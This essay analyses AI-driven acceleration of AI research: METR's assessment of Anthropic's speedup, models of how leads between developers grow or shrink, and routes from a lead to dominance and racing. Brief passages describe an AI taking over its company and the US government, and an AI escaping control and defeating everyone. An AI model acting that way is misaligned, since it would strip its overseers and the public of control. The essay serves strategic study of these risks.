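The lag is constant within each column. Starting a year before T, an analyst could correctly report every month that the follower was four months behind, even as the leader went from a third more able than the follower to many times more able.

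Faster progress turns the same time lag into a larger capability gap even without any approach to infinity. At the usual frontier pace of 14 ECI points a year, a five-month lag is a gap of about six points, and at twice that pace it is about 12.

### Followers that learn from the leader

A fixed lag is itself an assumption. Followers catch up by copying methods, distilling models and hiring staff, and they have more to copy when they are further behind. A simple equation combines this with the leader's faster pace:

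dG/dt = (a − b) − λG

G is the gap, in months of normal progress, meaning the progress developers made in a month before AI sped up their research. The leader's pace is a, and b is the pace the follower could manage without learning from the leader. λ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower absorbs each month. The gap stops changing when the two sides of the equation balance, at

G = (a − b) / λ

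The following numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. If the leader's pace is 1, the follower's unaided pace is 0.3, and the follower absorbs a tenth of the gap each month (λ = 0.1), the gap settles at seven months. If AI doubles both paces, the gap settles at 14 months. If the leader also releases less and so halves λ, it settles at 28 months.

At a pace of 2, however, the leader makes 14 months of normal progress in seven calendar months. So after both paces doubled, the backward-looking gap would still be seven months, but the difference in ability would be twice as large.

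The gap takes about 1/λ months to move most of the way to its new level, or ten months if λ is 0.1. Six months after both paces doubled, the gap would have grown from seven months of normal progress to only ten, and after a year to 12. If λ were also halved, the gap would be about 12 months after six months and 16 after a year, still far from its new level of 28. A short takeoff could therefore end long before the gap reached its new level.

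So far the equation treats the leader's pace as given, but a better model may make its owner's research faster. Suppose each month of normal progress that a developer has made adds s to its pace. The leader, being G months ahead, then gains sG on the follower, and the equation becomes

dG/dt = (a − b) − (λ − s)G

where a and b are now the paces at the start. If s is smaller than λ, the gap still settles, though at a higher level. If s is equal or larger, the gap never stops growing. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hanson is, in these terms, about whether a lead feeds itself faster than it leaks.

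### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how much AI sped up developers' research beyond what the developers chose to announce. The best evidence now comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. METR saw performance data for unreleased models but could not freely use those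 models or Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, and that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not be surprising.

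Public scores also suggest that progress is speeding up. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by almost 30 points a year between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, twice the usual pace at the frontier. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares only two models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

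These findings cover well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR was unsure how far the findings apply to messier work, and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers mostly can't check why METR reached its conclusion.

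According to METR, Anthropic's reason was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. If that is the real reason, Anthropic is trying to keep λ low because it believes its rivals don't yet know some of what makes it fast and could use that knowledge if they had it.

Bot Mutiny also reports two complications. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

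Anthropic's statements had come close to METR's figure. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's leading indicators.

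The exact number mattered because Anthropic had tied safety commitments to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What twice the pace implies

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If c is the yearly growth from compute and m is the yearly growth from methods, both on a logarithmic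 scale, doubling the total requires methods to supply 2(m + c) − c, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving tenfold, as in Ho's best guess, the factor is 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Better methods in turn come from both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

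If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling output takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates a multiple of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speedup here is as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues per person.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's result. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because staff are bad at judging their own speedup. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, called a true fourfold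 speedup very unlikely at that time. If the staff figure is right, either the skeptics were too cautious or the tools improved enormously in half a year.

Individual tasks can speed up far more than research as a whole. Tom's Hardware reports that on an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 made training code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Overall progress only doubled, so research must be limited mostly by things other than tasks like this one.

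#### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, credit AI with a 1.7-fold speedup, about what 80 percent of METR's 0.9 of extra pace would give. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Progress due to AI was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had found that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

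All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

They reach these dates in several ways, and the results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods aren't very independent, because most of them start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data on automation or its employees' reports. An error at Anthropic would therefore shift nearly all the results together. The group published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though it thought such errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

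The forecast also allows a crude estimate of s. One version of the group's model uses an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. Anthropic made about 12 months of normal progress between those dates, at twice the old pace, so each month of normal progress added about 0.04 to its pace. With λ at 0.1 and the other illustrative values unchanged, the gap would settle at about 12 months of normal progress instead of seven. With λ at 0.05, it would settle at 70 months, but no takeoff would last long enough for the gap to grow that large. When s and λ are close, a small change in leaks has a large effect on the lead.

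### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The main objection is that Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after the same method sped up OpenAI's progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that turned to METR's report in November 2026, points out that the ECI frontier had already doubled its pace once, in mid-to-late 2024, with the first reasoning models. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

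This reading implies almost the opposite of METR's for parity. Adopting a known method is ordinary catching up. It speeds a company up once, and its rivals either have already made the same gain or still can, whereas a company whose AI improves its own research could keep accelerating.

One of METR's own results gives the objection some support. When METR included every developer's models, Anthropic's speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A late start by Anthropic on reasoning would also help explain the drop, because the other companies' scores from 2024 and 2025 already included the jump from reasoning.

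The shape of the curve is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A bigger model gives a company one jump but does not directly make its research faster. Even in this version, though, the slope is steeper after the jump, and it roughly matches the AI Futures Project's figure.

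Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue on the steeper line. He was more surprised that others were surprised. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, although six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

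METR's guess of 80 percent deserves some weight because its team saw evidence about the causes that the critics did not see. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, though, and the acceleration is better established than its cause.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

The gap grows much faster if only the leader accelerates than if everyone does. With the leader's pace at 2 and the follower's pace still at 0.3, the illustrative gap settles at 17 months of normal progress instead of 14.

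OpenAI has published the most about its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The company's next goal is a full AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙玥 on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human researcher worked. The article also reports that the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000.

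Time spent working isn't the same as research progress. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company cautions that its compute had also grown a lot, so agents were not the only cause. The agents mostly wrote code, fixed problems and monitored training runs, while people still decided what to work on and when to stop. OpenAI expects its overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures.

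The ECI scores given earlier allow a rough comparison of results.

| Developer | Points gained in 2025 | Points gained in 2026 | Rate per year in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16 | 24 (to 9 November) | 28 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 14 (to late October) | 17 |
| Google | 18 | 13 (to late October) | 16 |
| Best Chinese developer | 13 | 11 (to late July) | 19 |

Only Anthropic has come close to doubling its pace. OpenAI sped up somewhat, and Google did not. The Chinese figure overstates China's pace because the period it covers ends just after Kimi K3. If the period had ended a month earlier, the rate would have been about 15 points a year. Chinese developers also use coding agents, including American ones, and AI is surely saving them some time, but their public scores don't show a clear acceleration that could be attributed to it.

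This pattern is some evidence against the view that AI explains most of Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's models were about as good for most of the year, and its researchers used them heavily, so OpenAI should have had a similar speedup. It may have appeared in models that OpenAI has not released, or in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came too late for the table. Anthropic may also use its agents better. If OpenAI's next models improve as quickly as Anthropic's did, that would greatly strengthen the case that AI is driving the acceleration and that the two companies will remain near parity.

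### Whether progress would keep accelerating

A single doubling of the pace of progress would leave the leaders about as many months apart as before. A lead would grow without limit only if progress kept accelerating, as it would in a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips.

In Forethought's 2025 papers on this idea, the outcome depends on a parameter r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. If AI does all the research and the effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes four months. With r = 2, the next three take 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 14 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes four months. With r = 0.5,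 the next three take 8, 16 and 32 months, and progress keeps slowing.

A value of r above 1 also makes lags more dangerous. With r = 2, software efficiency follows 1/(T − t)², which squares the ratios in the earlier table. The leader would be four times as efficient as a follower with a four-month lag at four months before T, and 25 times as efficient at one month before T.

#### Limits on compute for experiments

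Researchers need chips to test ideas, and a leader can't double its chips as quickly as its AI software improves. Under Cotra's assumption that labor and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labor alone raises research effort by only 41 percent. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1.

Tom Davidson, who wrote one of the Forethought papers with Tom Houlden, reconsidered the question after METR's report. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in ECI scores brought a large rise in labor. The third stage also looks slightly stronger to Davidson.

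Chips matter in the second stage. Some economists hold the strongest version of the bottleneck view, which implies that extra labor should have made little difference while compute grew at its old rate. Davidson thinks a twofold speedup rules that version out. It doesn't rule out a compute shortage that starts to matter a bit later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Many good algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow without bigger training runs. METR found no obvious bottlenecks over the next year, which counts against both possibilities, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

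Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research looks much closer, but that an explosion afterwards looks only moderately more likely and "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) models the same contest with different variables. The outcome depends mostly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Better coding matters less and less because experiments still have to wait for chips. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives.

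Better taste also has a ceiling. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who pick the best available idea to test with probability β and otherwise pick at random. They differ only in β. If a fraction r of random picks succeed (unrelated to Forethought's r), a researcher succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. When good ideas are rare, a researcher with β = 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. But raising β from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 made the simulated researcher only 2 to 12 percent faster.

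Once two companies' AI systems both choose experiments very well, a small advantage in judgment helps little, and the company that can run more experiments makes more progress, whether it is the leader or a follower. Luuk's simulation has a fixed set of ideas to discover, while the real supply may never run out. The simulation therefore shows how the gains from better judgment could level off, but not that AI research is near that point.

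Applying an improvement takes time too. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better training methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. If each round of training takes two months, a company can complete at most six rounds a year, however quickly its AI finds better methods.

### How a lead could shrink

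Diminishing returns generally help followers, because they can copy the leader's ideas with less effort than the leader spent finding them. If ideas become harder to find but no harder to copy, the leader's pace falls but λ does not, so the gap closes.

There may also be a limit to how efficient AI software can be on a given number of chips. The leader's software would reach it first and stop improving. A follower four months behind would have equally good software four months later, though those months could be very important. Only the difference in hardware would then remain, so such a limit would protect parity between companies with similar amounts of compute much better than parity between the United States and China.

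#### A leader that slows down

A leader might slow down for safety. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. According to Brinsa, Amodei also called in September for the industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a halt by one company would change who leads but have no broader effect. This argument is stronger when rivals are close, because a leader that is two months ahead can't pause for six months without losing first place.

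In the illustrative model, a full pause by the leader sets a to zero. A follower that starts seven months behind, with an unaided pace of 0.3 and λ at 0.1, needs about 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. If everyone slowed to half the normal pace, the gap would settle at 3.5 months of normal progress. A shared slowdown therefore preserves parity better than a pause by the leader alone, since the follower eventually overtakes a paused leader.

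#### Theft

Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model's weights. Stolen weights close the gap at once, and the thief can run the leader's AI researchers. A recipe is far less data to smuggle out, but the thief still needs the chips and time to train a model with it.

Neither theft removes the causes of the gap. If stolen weights close the gap completely while the leader's pace is 2, the follower's is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, half of the old 14-month gap returns within seven months. Having a better AI would probably raise the follower's pace too, so the gap would return more slowly. A follower with fewer chips would have to keep stealing to stay level.

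### Slow, middling and fast takeoffs

Suppose AI produces the progress that would normally take 60 months, at three different speeds. The table applies the illustrative model to two followers. The first starts seven months behind the leader, like the best Chinese developers. The second starts 2.5 months behind, like a close American rival, and its unaided pace is three quarters of the leader's. AI speeds up every developer by the same factor, and λ stays at 0.1.

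| Takeoff | Pace | Length | Final gap, first follower | Final gap, second follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2× | 30 months | 14 months of normal progress | 5 |
| Middling | 5× | 12 months | 27 | 9 |
| Fast | 30× | 2 months | 44 | 16 |

In the slow case, near-parity lasts. The first follower starts and ends almost seven calendar months behind the leader, though the gap in ability doubles. It has time to copy methods, hire people and buy chips, and several developers can remain near the frontier. Davidson's expectation of a two- to threefold speedup without an explosion is close to this case, and METR's estimate for Anthropic already matches the slow case's pace.

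The middle case is harder on followers that lack chips. The first follower ends more than two years of normal progress behind, even though its lag in calendar time has fallen to a little over five months. The close American rival ends nine months of normal progress behind, which is about how far behind Chinese developers have been in recent years. Parity among the American leaders would be strained, and parity between the two countries would probably end unless theft or a slowdown restored it.

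In the fast case, the first follower's six-week lag amounts to more than three and a half years of normal progress. Even the close rival has fallen more than a year behind by that measure. Neither has had time to learn much from the leader, because in two months a follower at this rate learns less than a fifth of what separates it from the leader.

These results depend heavily on λ staying the same. If absorption sped up as much as research did, the gaps would stay at seven and 2.5 months of normal progress in all three cases. Part of absorption might speed up that much, since an AI researcher can read a rival's paper in minutes and start testing the method the same day. But distillation would still depend on the leader's releases, and nobody can build a data center in two months, so American followers would probably keep up better than Chinese ones.

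The fast case also needs the most to go right for the leader, which has to train new models and run experiments at thirty times the old pace on nearly the same chips. In December 2025, before METR's report, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and 60 percent that it would take less than three. The evidence since then makes an early start to takeoff much more likely, but it bears less on how long takeoff will last.

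## When a lead becomes dominance, and how rivals respond

A developer can leave its rivals far behind without becoming the only power. If American models pulled two years ahead of Chinese ones, China would still have its army, factories and nuclear weapons. The leader couldn't overrule its rivals until it had turned its better AI into power they couldn't withstand.

### From a better model to dominance

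To turn its lead into dominance, the leader has to get through four steps. Its AI must do research faster than anyone else's, the research must produce new technology, factories must make that technology in quantity, and the technology must overcome rivals' defenses. Faster AI progress helps most with the first step.

New technology takes time to build even after the main discovery. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb nearly seven years later, in July 1945, and having the bomb did not give it control of the world. AI could shorten the thinking and calculation, but people or robots would still have to build the reactors and refine the uranium.

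Production is even slower. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Suppose a leader starts with 1,000 excellent military robots and doubles the number every three months. After six months it has 4,000, too few to threaten a large army. It takes two years to reach 256,000, which might be enough.

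A leader could skip the production step by using software alone, for example to disable a rival's power grid or manipulate its politics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AI has taken over the company.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest defense to overcome. If a rival has 400 warheads it can deliver, and the leader destroys or intercepts 99 percent of them, the other four can still destroy four cities. AI might help the leader find missile launchers and submarines, or attack the systems that command them, but the leader would need to be almost certain of success before it acted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that merely seeming able to disarm a rival is dangerous. A country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to keep them ready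 to launch at the slightest warning.

Rivals also have the easier job at this stage because, as Wu notes, they only have to block the leader and don't need the means to dominate anyone themselves. But nuclear deterrence protects only states, so it wouldn't help Google if Anthropic's models made Google's worthless. It also wouldn't stop one country from slowly outgrowing another.

### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

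Kokotajlo (2019) makes the case for worrying about small leads in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He starts from Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could dominate, because many countries and companies shared in the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo replies that none of them was ever far enough ahead. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it moves 100 times as fast. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive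 advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

| Lead | Worth at 10× speed | Worth at 100× speed | Speed at which it is worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 years | 50 years | 60× |
| Two years | 20 years | 200 years | 15× |

By this argument, a two-year lead is enough across most of Christiano's range, but a six-month lead is enough only near the top. Kokotajlo's post overstates the six-month lead by equating it with 15 to 150 years, when its own figures give 5 to 50.

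Kokotajlo also has to explain how a lead could last. He imagines projects that can each publish a discovery or hoard it. Every project can use its own hoard and everything public, so the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. Leaks would reduce this advantage, but he expects them to happen at roughly today's rate because people would behave much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

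#### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose AI researchers make 100 useful discoveries a year, and the leader has 50 that nobody else knows. That is a six-month lead. If research becomes ten times as fast and all the new discoveries are public, rivals can make those 50 discoveries in about 18 days. The leader is still ahead by the same 50 discoveries, so the speedup hasn't increased its advantage. A two-year lead would likewise shrink to 73 days.

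The lead in time stays fixed only if every project shares nothing. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

One reader replied that the mistake affected only the timing, not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible, but thought the corrected argument supported "something close to the opposite conclusion". Another reader suggested that spying and leaks would speed up less than technology, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo thought this would matter, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He still predicted that a decisive advantage was probably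 more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

The remaining argument depends on how much of the important research one project does in private. Kokotajlo guessed that 30 percent at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. This isn't far-fetched, since the leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret, but three or four of them are doing so at the same time.

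### Whether anyone could hold a large enough lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, and find it plausible that AI at any level would be unable to dominate AI from the level just below, so that the leader would need a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. People who want their country to race tend to assume instead that at some level AI can dominate everything weaker, even AI one level below.

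They don't say how long a level takes. If each takes two months, a six-month lead is three levels and a two-year lead is 12, both short of the 15 in their example. But if progress becomes five times as fast and the lag stays at six months, the lead grows to 15 levels. Their argument therefore depends less on the size of the required gap than on whether anyone could keep a six-month lead during a takeoff.

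They give several reasons why this would be hard, including cheap copying and the theft of model weights. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that expected to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

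A two-year lead gives rivals four times as long to steal or destroy it as a six-month lead does. The six-month leader's best hope is to achieve dominance before rivals react, which requires a fast takeoff. However, better AI might improve the leader's security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their points is conclusive.

Their answer to the possibility of an intelligence explosion is weaker. They argue that very rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no human group would have a decisive advantage. That gives governments a good reason not to race. But if AI systems count as powers, an AI that escaped control and defeated everyone else would still be a single power.

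### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if AI and robots did all the work. A larger economy could then build more workers and so grow faster, which gives

output at time t = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If k is 0.05, a country that starts with an output of 2 has 20 after nine years, and one that starts with 1 has only 1.8. The larger economy was twice the size of the smaller one and is now 11 times the size.

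Trade weakens this argument, because the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow that bloc, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

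He estimates that soon after human-level AI arrives, physical capital such as factories and robots could double in about a year. If American output doubled that fast while output elsewhere stayed the same, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to 32 percent in six months and to 57 percent in two years. By this generous test, a two-year lead could be enough for dominance, but not a six-month lead.

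A single company would find it much harder. Davidson supposes that one starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Its capital would have to double every three weeks to do this in six months, or every 12 weeks to do it in two years. He first thought growth this fast unlikely, but later decided that an intelligence explosion would make it more plausible. The company would also need a monopoly on frontier AI, which is impossible while near-parity lasts.

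#### Copying at human speed

Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that technology spreads. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German factories, and much of the new machinery would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology in the country.

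In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that if the leader's economy is moving 100 times as fast as usual and German engineers take apart its products at the usual speed, whatever they learn will be obsolete by the time they can use it. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be older, and that at the pace of *AI 2027*, a project six months behind might do research only a hundredth as fast.

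Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that six months at that pace is like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he thought the explosion in software might end years before the boom in factories and robots, so other countries would get equally good AI and have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two to overlap, so that a six-month lead would be enough.

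Kokotajlo seems right about a rival that has only old AI, but Davidson's point about competition between sellers matters more here. If two American companies have about equally good AI, each has a reason to sell its best AI to Germany before the other does. Parity among American companies would then help other countries keep up with the United States, even if they had no good models of their own.

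A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim resources before its rivals can. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was briefly far ahead might claim most of the rest. Even if its rivals later caught up technologically, they might never have as many resources.

### How near-equals race

If both sides believe that the first to build very powerful AI will dominate, each has a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how advocates of racing see the payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

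They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone, because even the winner may not dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still never worse than restraint. It yields the same payoff if the other side holds back and one point more if the other side races. Their argument also depends on their claims that racing provokes the other side to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

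#### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of such a race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. There are n teams. Chance gives each a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and if µ is small, risk-taking does.

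The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Their result is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can still win if it cuts its safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Cutting safety is worthwhile only if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which means s is larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e, up to the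 maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

The table shows the winner's safety and the chance of disaster. The basic case has two teams, with µ and e both at 1, and each later column changes one of these. In the second row, x is the winner's own capability.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Basic case | Five teams | e = 0.5 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
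| No one's capability | µ/(en) | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger µ. More teams make it more dangerous if they know everything or nothing about one another's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger when µ is small but reduce it when µ is large. This is because only weak teams take risks when µ is large, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

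The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because teams then can't tell when cutting corners would win. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on µ and e, as the last two columns show.

In this model, near-parity is dangerous. Suppose taking every possible precaution would delay a company by a year, enmity is 1 and everyone knows who is ahead. A leader then takes a sixth of the possible precautions if its lead is two months, half if it is six months, and all of them if it is two years. The leading American companies are typically two or three months apart, so under these assumptions the leader would take only a sixth to a quarter of the precautions.

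The model assumes, though, that the first AI determines the whole outcome. If a developer can survive coming second, losing is less bad, so e is lower. With e at 0.25, the six-month leader takes full precautions and the two-month leader takes two thirds of them. So if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead isn't decisive, closely matched rivals who believe this should also race less recklessly.

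### Threats of sabotage

In their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping anyone from gaining dominance through mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major power would threaten to disable any project that tried to build superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. According to Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the military risks the paper describes include drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberweapons.

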